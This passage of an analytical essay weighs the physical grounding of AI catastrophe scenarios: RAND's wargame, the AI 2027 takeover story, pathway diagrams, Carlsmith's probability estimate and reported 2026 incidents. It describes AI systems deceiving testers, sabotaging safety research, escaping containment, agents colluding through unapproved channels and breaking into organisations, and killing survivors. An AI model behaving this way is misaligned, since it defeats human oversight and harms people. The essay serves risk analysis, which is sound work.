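The AI in the story builds a worldwide robot force before it attacks, which overcomes the main obstacle RAND identified, isolated communities. The robots also meet RAND's requirement that the AI keep running without human maintainers. Lifland says the AI is in no hurry and waits until it is almost certain that it can survive by itself.

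However, he presents the biological weapons as one possible mechanism rather than a forecast. He thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once people defer to an AI with the wrong goals and let it run everything. The team's main claim is that an AI could get into that position, and proving that such a disease is impossible wouldn't refute it. Calculations like RAND's therefore can't test that claim.

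The AI in *AI 2027* has its own goals but stays inside the company that made it, although many people would expect it to escape. Lifland gives partly physical reasons for this on AXRP. The leading companies control most of the chips that could run such an AI. An escaped copy would have few chips, would fall behind the AIs still inside the companies, and would risk discovery. If it stayed, it could use the company's computers and win the trust of powerful people. This step in the scenario has better physical grounding than most because it depends partly on who controls the chips, and people can count those.

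The AI would have less to lose by escaping if it couldn't control what comes next, for example if its developers were about to replace it with an AI that had different goals. Lifland also mentions the scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. As he remembers it, the AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it.

The two routes would produce different warning signs. An escaped AI would need computing power, so somebody might notice chips doing work nobody had assigned. An AI that stayed inside the company would leave few traces outside it. The best evidence might be signs that it was sabotaging safety research, which probably only the company's staff would see.

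### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

People who noticed that they had lost control of an AI would still have to decide what to do. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied how American officials might respond. One of those colleagues, Michael Vermeer, also wrote RAND's study of extinction. The four researchers argue that governments will probably make much of their AI policy during crises, and that games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter.

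The RAND team designed two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people and ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025 with different groups. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Each session had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have happened around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn takes place a week later, when investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

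The players' decisions in the first turn depended heavily on who they thought had attacked:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example against Taiwan.
- If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was an AI acting alone, they wanted China's help at once to lock down computer networks.

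A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in every group wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Players found the second turn harder, and many thought the United States might have almost no way to respond to an AI that had spread so far. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could get companies to switch them off. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, in case an AI had already taken over the software. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would also damage equipment that people need.

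One group pointed out that officials could no longer trust the telephone and internet networks they would need to coordinate a response. In two sessions, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy connected machines themselves. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others worried that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

These conclusions are useful for judging how well prepared the government is, but they are not evidence that the attack could happen, because Smith and colleagues gave the AI its powers in advance. Nobody tested whether an AI could spread through the world's computers in a week or run a factory it had seized. The researchers acknowledged that it is unclear how a loss of control would occur.

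The four groups reached similar conclusions, but they had all received nearly the same briefing. Players told that an AI has compromised the power grid will naturally ask for backup systems. A two-hour session with a dozen people also leaves each person only about ten minutes to speak, minus the time spent on briefings.

The RAND team plans to repeat the exercise with changes, such as giving players a way to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those sessions with the first four could show whether being able to trace the attack improves decisions or whether players only think it would.

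### Hazards, events and consequences

A pathway diagram is a scenario without the characters and most of the plot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents one for each of six risks, using terms from engineering standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, an *event* is a change in circumstances, and a *consequence* is what follows from the event. For example, a can of petrol in a garage is a hazard, a spark is an event, and the burnt garage is a consequence.

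| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | A model that can help make them | Someone releases a weapon | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model that can hack | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |

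Chin then expands each row into a flowchart, which helps show where people could intervene. For biological weapons, they could limit what the model can do or prepare to contain an outbreak. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the proposed measures come before the hazard exists, such as halting development when AI gets close to automating its own research.

In the loss-of-control row of Chin's diagram, one box covers almost everything in dispute. That box, "Creates biological weapons and builds drones", includes the pathogen, the factories, the energy supply and the search for survivors. Chin took this example from *AI 2027* and calls it fictitious, so the diagram adds no evidence beyond the narrative.

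Chin also observes that people who argue for a sudden loss of control typically don't describe a concrete physical route. They start from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that many goals would give an AI reasons to seek power and resources. From these they conclude that a superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe by default. If they are right, the priority is to avoid building such an AI or to give it the right goals, and how it would kill people matters much less. This explains why so few researchers have worked out the later steps, but it doesn't make those steps better supported.

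Chin offers the 1973 coup in Chile as a historical parallel. The armed forces overthrew an elected government, which shows that a state can quickly lose control to an organisation it relies on. But the Chilean armed forces already had soldiers and weapons, which an AI would first have to obtain.

By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, every arrow in such a diagram needs its own argument. They add that blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that route, but other routes may remain open, and the same weakness may affect several of them. They describe the overall problem as a gap:

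gap = what AI systems can do − what people can do to monitor, restrain and stop them

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they acknowledge, so the formula can't produce a number. A growing gap would not prove that people had lost control, because their safeguards might still be strong enough. A gap that stayed the same could already be dangerous. Like their framework, Chin's diagrams contain no probabilities.

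### What the break-ins of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

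According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. Even though OpenAI was running the agents itself, this finding came about a week after the attack ended, roughly the same interval as between the two turns of RAND's exercise. A government trying to trace a similar attack would depend on companies for much of its information, as RAND's players had noted.

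Other companies have had similar problems. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest break-in was in April.

These incidents replace some assumptions about the first links with observations. AI agents have attacked real organisations that nobody told them to attack. Large numbers of them have worked together without permission, and their developers did not stop them in time. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that any of this would happen outside a story or a staged demonstration.

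The incidents are weaker evidence about the goals of AI systems. The test required OpenAI's agents to hack, but they chose the wrong target. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. This supports Sienicki and Sienicki's argument that an AI can do harm without hostility towards people. The agents' behaviour looks much less like that of the AI in *AI 2027*, which avoids any action that might expose it and waits years before it attacks.

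Whatever leads one agent to join an attack is likely to affect others running the same or similar models, so the decisions of 700 such agents are not independent. To calculate how often such break-ins happen, researchers also need to know how many comparable tests ended normally.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six barriers that would have to fail in turn on one illustrative route to an existential catastrophe. The table applies their list to the story and to the Hugging Face attack.

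| Barrier | Race ending of *AI 2027* | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI the right goals | Fails | Agents attacked an unauthorised target |
| Detecting problems through tests | The AI deceives its testers | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack |
| Containing the AI | The company deploys it, so it has no need to escape | Failed |
| Governance | The committee decides to continue | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
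| Intervention | Officials accept almost all of the AI's advice | OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| Survival and recovery | Drones kill the survivors | Not tested |

The attack on Hugging Face gives no information about whether an AI could make a pathogen, run a factory without people or keep its own power supply working. It also can't show whether people could still intervene against an AI that governments and companies depended on. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled the computers the agents were running on and could still shut the agents down.

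## Multiplying the steps in Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe

Chin's diagrams show the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely each step is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the probabilities. Righetti did something similar for bioterrorism, as did Murray and colleagues for cyberattacks, but they could base some of their inputs on past attacks. No AI has disempowered humanity, so Carlsmith had to rely on judgement for every probability.

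The rule for combining two steps is:

chance that A and B both happen = chance of A × chance of B if A has happened

The last term is a *conditional probability*. For each step in a chain, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the man with the garden hose decides to flood his neighbour's cellar, and that one hose in five would reach the window. Multiplying these gives 2%, but a man who has decided to flood the cellar will buy a longer hose if he needs one. The chance that his hose reaches might therefore be 80%, which makes the answer 8%.

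### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls *APS systems* (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity, so the estimate includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

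| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
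| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for doubt as well as for concern. For example, specialised programs might do most of the work people want from APS systems, and testing might expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. He describes his numbers as unstable and subjective.

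In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new figures for the premises. Becoming certain of the first two premises would have raised the product only to 9.9%, so he must have raised at least one later premise or given more weight to routes outside the six. The changes could have been modest. For example, raising the first five premises to 75%, 90%, 50%, 70% and 45% gives 10.1%.

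In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith discussed people who become much more worried whenever a stronger AI model appears. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprises them. If they could have predicted it, they should have been more worried already, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%.

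### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Premise 5 contains the main physical claim, that AI systems could overcome human resistance on a global scale. Premise 4 requires only $1 trillion in damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the country's government kept functioning.

To support premise 5, Carlsmith lists ways an AI could gain power and what might limit them. Hacking could bring it money and computing power, but its success would depend on the defences of the time. It could develop new technology, but that might require laboratories and slow experiments. Automated factories would be easier for it to control than ones that need workers. It could also threaten people with weapons, or attack their supplies of food and water. He adds that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully,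 by selling things people want.

He offers these as illustrations and stresses that an AI seeking power may not get it. He doesn't calculate how much computing power or how many factories an AI would need, or how long it would take to get them. The 40% is his judgement of how these routes compare with people's ability to respond. Studies of robot production and chip supply can help show how quickly some of the routes could work, but they don't provide a probability to replace his.

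Carlsmith also discusses a common argument by analogy, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He finds it suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Disempowerment also depends on how people react to earlier failures. Carlsmith expected *warning shots*, in which weaker systems break out of test environments or gain access to resources without permission. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. Such incidents could lead to new laws or better methods. They could also lead developers to train away the visible behaviour without changing the AI's goals, and the next system might then hide its intentions better.

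### How far the result moves

The table shows what happens to the 5.1% when one or two premises change and the others stay at Carlsmith's original values.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 is certain | 7.9% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |
| Premise 5 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both fall to 10% | 0.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both rise to 80% | 20.6% |

Raising the probabilities of just two premises from 10% to 80% multiplies the final estimate by 64. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

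### Whether multiplication understates the risk

Some critics think that splitting a catastrophe into many premises makes it look less likely than it is, an error they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. It can happen when forecasters treat related premises as independent. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise has a 50% chance by itself, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is 26%, because if premise 3 is true, control is probably hard, which makes the other two more likely.

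Forecasters may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, even if every step is practically certain. Carlsmith checked for this by regrouping his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

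The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, an AI that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, thought it more natural to ask how many ways things could go wrong. Multiplying the steps can then make catastrophe look likely. If avoiding it required six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of avoiding it. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that this kind of criticism raised real questions, but argued that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true.

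In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates raised nearly the opposite concern, that a few very high values can dominate the average when the steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. He used a geometric mean, which gives high values less weight. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while their ordinary average is about 5%. A commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* thought Bates was far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice. The ordinary average seems better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it gives the worst possibilities their full weight.

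### Probabilities without past cases

A more basic objection is that nobody has good grounds for any of the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare AI with risks that researchers can estimate. Car insurers use a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them because the process is purely physical.

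Neither kind of support exists for AI. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology, and people are worried about future systems.

Forecasters' track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A good record of forecasting elections therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

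Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates like Carlsmith's. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful to policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Carlsmith's 5% is nothing like a measured accident rate. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so their objection doesn't show that the risk is small. They suspect that estimates are inflated, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Carlsmith notes the same bias among his own friends and colleagues.

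### What engineers do differently

Nuclear and aerospace engineers also multiply probabilities, in a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. They often use a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. Suppose a cooling system stops only if both its pumps fail, and test records show that each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the system will fail about 11 times in 10,000. The power supply causes about ten of those 11 failures, and engineers can test all three parts.

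Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this is hard to copy. Engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. The model may fail in a way that nobody put in the diagram, and its behaviour can change whenever its developers retrain it.

Their version of the method starts with a systematic list of an AI's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, so that assessors don't examine only the best-known dangers. They trace how each item could lead to harm in society and record their evidence and assumptions. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

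This would make it easier to check an estimate and find out which assumption matters most, but the failure rates would still be missing. The uncertainty would also grow with each multiplication, as it does in estimates of soot from a nuclear war.

### Where forecasters disagree

Splitting the argument into premises lets two people compare their answers step by step. The company Good Judgment asked a group of *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to assess Carlsmith's argument. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

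| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Carlsmith divided by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. The largest gap by far is at premise 5. If they had accepted his 40% there, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. Carlsmith thinks the disagreement about premise 6 is mostly about ethics.

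The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people assess two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median of the three people's overall estimates is 9%. The wording of the question may also matter. When asked about a longer period, the same project's forecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070.

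Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on events decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar divide over the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

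Public figures' estimates differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of "doom" ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. These aren't directly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

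*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a follow-up study that compared sceptics, who put the risk at 0.1%, with a concerned group, who put it at 25%. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics expected large changes to happen slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two sides had hardly moved closer after eight weeks of discussion, when the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

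Lohn thinks a single probability can hide what such people disagree about. He suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't, and treating the rest as ignorance. He then calculates:

probability = certainty of catastrophe ÷ (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

A sceptic might be 0.05% certain of catastrophe and 49.95% certain that there won't be one, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. A concerned expert might also be 0.05% certain of catastrophe but only 0.15% certain that there won't be one, which gives 25%. They would agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn can't tell whether this describes the real groups, because the researchers asked participants for only one number.

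## Where the physical grounding of AI scenarios is weaker

People who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree partly about how much evidence supports each link. The table compares the cases by what researchers could measure or calculate.

| Case | Source term | Calibration data | Physical bound | Link resting most on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Heat from a bomb | Alpha-particle range, later nitrogen fusion | Energy losses exceed gains | None of importance after the later measurements |
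| Nuclear winter | 5 to 150 Tg of soot | Wildfire smoke, volcanic cooling | Fuel in the cities | How much soot reaches the stratosphere |
| AI firing every warhead | 12,000 warheads | Nuclear tests | Fallout can't cover all farmland | How an AI would gain control |
| AI releasing greenhouse gases | Hundreds of millions of tons of gas | Measured heat absorption | About 7 °C from 400 million tons | How an AI would get the gas made |
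| Engineered pandemic | A pathogen that multiplies | Past epidemics, a trial with beginners | Almost none | How often people try, and whether it spreads |
| Attack on power grids | Electricity lost | Past blackouts, simulated networks | None for a global blackout | How a regional blackout becomes global |
| Self-copying machines | Mass of machines | Living cells, wartime factories | Waste heat | Whether machines can make all their own parts |
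| Takeover in *AI 2027* | None | Trends in AI tests | Supply of chips | How the AI kills almost everyone |
| Carlsmith's 5% | None | None | None | Whether AI could disempower humanity |

The weakly grounded steps in AI scenarios are mostly those where an AI, or a person using one, has to do something difficult. Other steps can be better grounded than those in scenarios without AI. For example, scientists know how much heat a ton of sulphur hexafluoride traps far better than they know how much soot a burning city produces.

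Nuclear winter also starts with a decision nobody can predict, but modellers can assume that cities are burning and use physics to calculate much of what follows. In many AI scenarios, unpredictable decisions keep shaping events until the end, so there is no point from which modellers can calculate the rest in this way.

### How RAND rated the evidence

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed six hazards in RAND's study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

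| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km across every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, less about when and with what global effects |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4 °C | Robust temperature forecasts for the near term, weaker ones for later decades |
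| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The RAND team thought asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only hazards with good enough evidence to conclude that a catastrophe was very unlikely. It considered AI poorly understood, along with deliberate pandemics and extreme climate change.

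Willis and colleagues considered AI fundamentally different from the other five risks because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". They thought it mainly makes other dangers worse, and compared it to petrol poured on a fire. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years, and asked what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. Two of them, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, later examined that question in RAND's 2025 study of extinction.

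The team suggested recovery measures, such as stockpiling food, for most of the other hazards, but none for AI, because they did not know what people would be recovering from. They list AI risk as increasing over the next decade in one table, but say in their summary that the uncertainty is too large to judge the change with any confidence.

The review's literature search ended in September 2023. Since then, researchers have run a laboratory trial with beginners and tested AI on simulated networks, and AI agents have broken into real companies. The review's conclusion that there is "little empirical evidence" is therefore out of date for the early steps in these scenarios, though it still fits later ones, such as running an industrial economy without people.

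### No agreed source term

Published estimates of soot from a nuclear war range from a few teragrams to nearly 300, but they are all estimates of the same physical quantity. A critic who thinks an estimate is too high can say which measurement would lower it. Many AI scenarios have no such quantity, because an AI can do physical harm only through something else, such as a pathogen, a missile or a power station.

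The table supports this explanation. Researchers can put the tonnage of the greenhouse gases into a climate calculation, but the takeover in *AI 2027* has no comparable quantity.

People can measure computing power by counting chips, but nobody has a figure for how much harm an AI could do per chip. The same chip can do more whenever somebody trains a better model, whereas a gram of a given kind of soot always absorbs about the same amount of sunlight.

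A source term doesn't always give a useful answer. For an engineered virus, the source term could be one infected traveller, and the death toll would depend almost entirely on what happened next.

### An opponent that chooses its route

Soot that rain washes out of the air won't find its way to the stratosphere by another route, but an AI trying to kill people could try other methods if one were blocked. As the Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND, ruling out the routes on a list does not rule out the rest.

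Suppose an AI could choose among ten routes, and each independently had a 5% chance of being workable. The chance that at least one would work is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If researchers proved five of them impossible, the chance would fall to 23%. If there were also 20 routes that nobody had thought of, each with the same 5% chance, then the chance that at least one of the remaining 25 would work is 72%.

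This example probably exaggerates the AI's advantage, because different routes often have the same requirements. Almost any plan to replace humanity needs electricity, spare parts and working chips. If an AI could not secure these, plans that nobody has described would fail too. RAND tried to identify such common needs with its four requirements, but it is hard to know how much of each an AI would need.

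People also adapt. A company that discovers a break-in can fix the flaw everywhere, which may close several routes at once. How much this helps depends on whether people notice the early attempts and have time to respond.

### Capability without a known ceiling

A nuclear war can't burn more fuel than the bombed cities contain, but nobody knows of a similar physical limit that would stop AI from becoming capable enough to take over.

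Physics limits how efficient computing can be, but today's chips are far from that limit. A modern AI chip uses about 700 watts to do roughly a million billion operations a second, which is about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, chips could become more than 200,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so thinking as well as a person doesn't require much power.

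Engineering or economic limits could stop AI progress much sooner than physical limits would. Willis and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who expect AI to keep improving quickly as developers use more data and computing power, and others who expect diminishing returns. Neither side can settle the dispute with a bounding calculation.

Greater intelligence would not remove the physical limits on other steps. A more intelligent AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and for a steelworks to be built, though it might need fewer experiments or find a quicker method. The lack of a known limit on intelligence therefore explains much of the disagreement about what AI will be able to work out, but less of the disagreement about how quickly it could act.

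### Harms that build up slowly

Some accounts of AI catastrophe don't describe a specific attack that researchers could model. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, where one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

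Kasirzadeh writes that these harms would cross "critical thresholds", but leaves others to set them. Epidemiologists have a clear threshold, a reproduction number of 1. Nobody knows how far trust in courts or elections could fall before a society could no longer recover from a financial crisis, or even what unit to measure that trust in.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence that requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept employing people would lose to competitors that didn't. Governments that got their revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to influence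 laws and public opinion.

Some researchers distinguish two economic outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Economists can measure some of the influence people might lose to AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of American economic output for more than a century. If that share fell to 6% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would stay the same, since 6% of the larger economy equals 60% of the original one. Living standards could therefore look healthy while people lost influence. The calculation can't show when they would become unable to regain it, because wages are only one source of power.

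Absolute disempowerment is easier to connect to physical quantities, because researchers can calculate how much land and energy people need to stay alive. It is harder to determine whether governments would let AI companies buy what people need to live. Chin thinks this disempowerment would result from many AI systems, with no single defining event, and that much of the response would be making sure people could still meet their needs.

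Oil states offer a partial test. Many governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes on workers are undemocratic. But Norway has remained a democracy since it found large oil fields in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. Oil states still need people to work as soldiers, police and engineers, so they can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

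*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment could provoke strikes or new laws, and customers without wages would buy less from the companies that pay for AI. These reactions could slow the process, but whether they would be strong enough depends on politics rather than on physical limits.

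### The case for concentrating on measured harms

If the physical evidence for a danger is weak, governments might reasonably give it less weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. (The Narayanan on RAND's team is a different person.) They expect AI to change society much as electricity did, through gradual adoption over decades. They consider this the most likely course but give no probabilities.

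Electricity shows why new technology can be slow to spread. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice and correct its harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A hospital with backup power is safer whether an AI, a criminal or a storm causes the blackout. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a follow-up essay on the downsides of such measures. In slides based on the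 original essay and also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judges that society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track".

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that concrete evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late. But it argues that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't spend much, for example, on preparing for an alien invasion.

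Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They object to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because such all-or-nothing thinking made the arms race more dangerous. They think AI's effects are more like nuclear winter, a complex disruption that spreads through global systems. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation, and fake images and recordings, which they say are already doing damage.

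The comparison with nuclear winter helps researchers think about indirect effects, but not measure them. Climate modellers can trace how soot from fires would cause harvests to fail. Researchers can count fake videos, but how those videos would lead to a state's collapse is at least as uncertain as many steps in a takeover scenario.

A larger problem is that evidence can be weak either because a danger is small or because nobody has been able to study it yet. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 12 years later, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A risk assessor in 1933 could not have given a source term for that bomb. The example shows that a lack of measurements can't by itself justify confidence that a technology is safe. It doesn't justify believing every warning, since many other predicted technologies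 never arrived.

The warning that drastic measures would backfire is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, challenges several of the essay's other assumptions, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has strict speed limits, and that controlling an AI is enough without giving it the right goals. If adoption took five years instead of forty, people would have much less time to learn from early failures. This objection weakens the case for waiting more than the case for resilience, because backup power and disease surveillance would help under either view.

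### The case for expecting a stronger player to win

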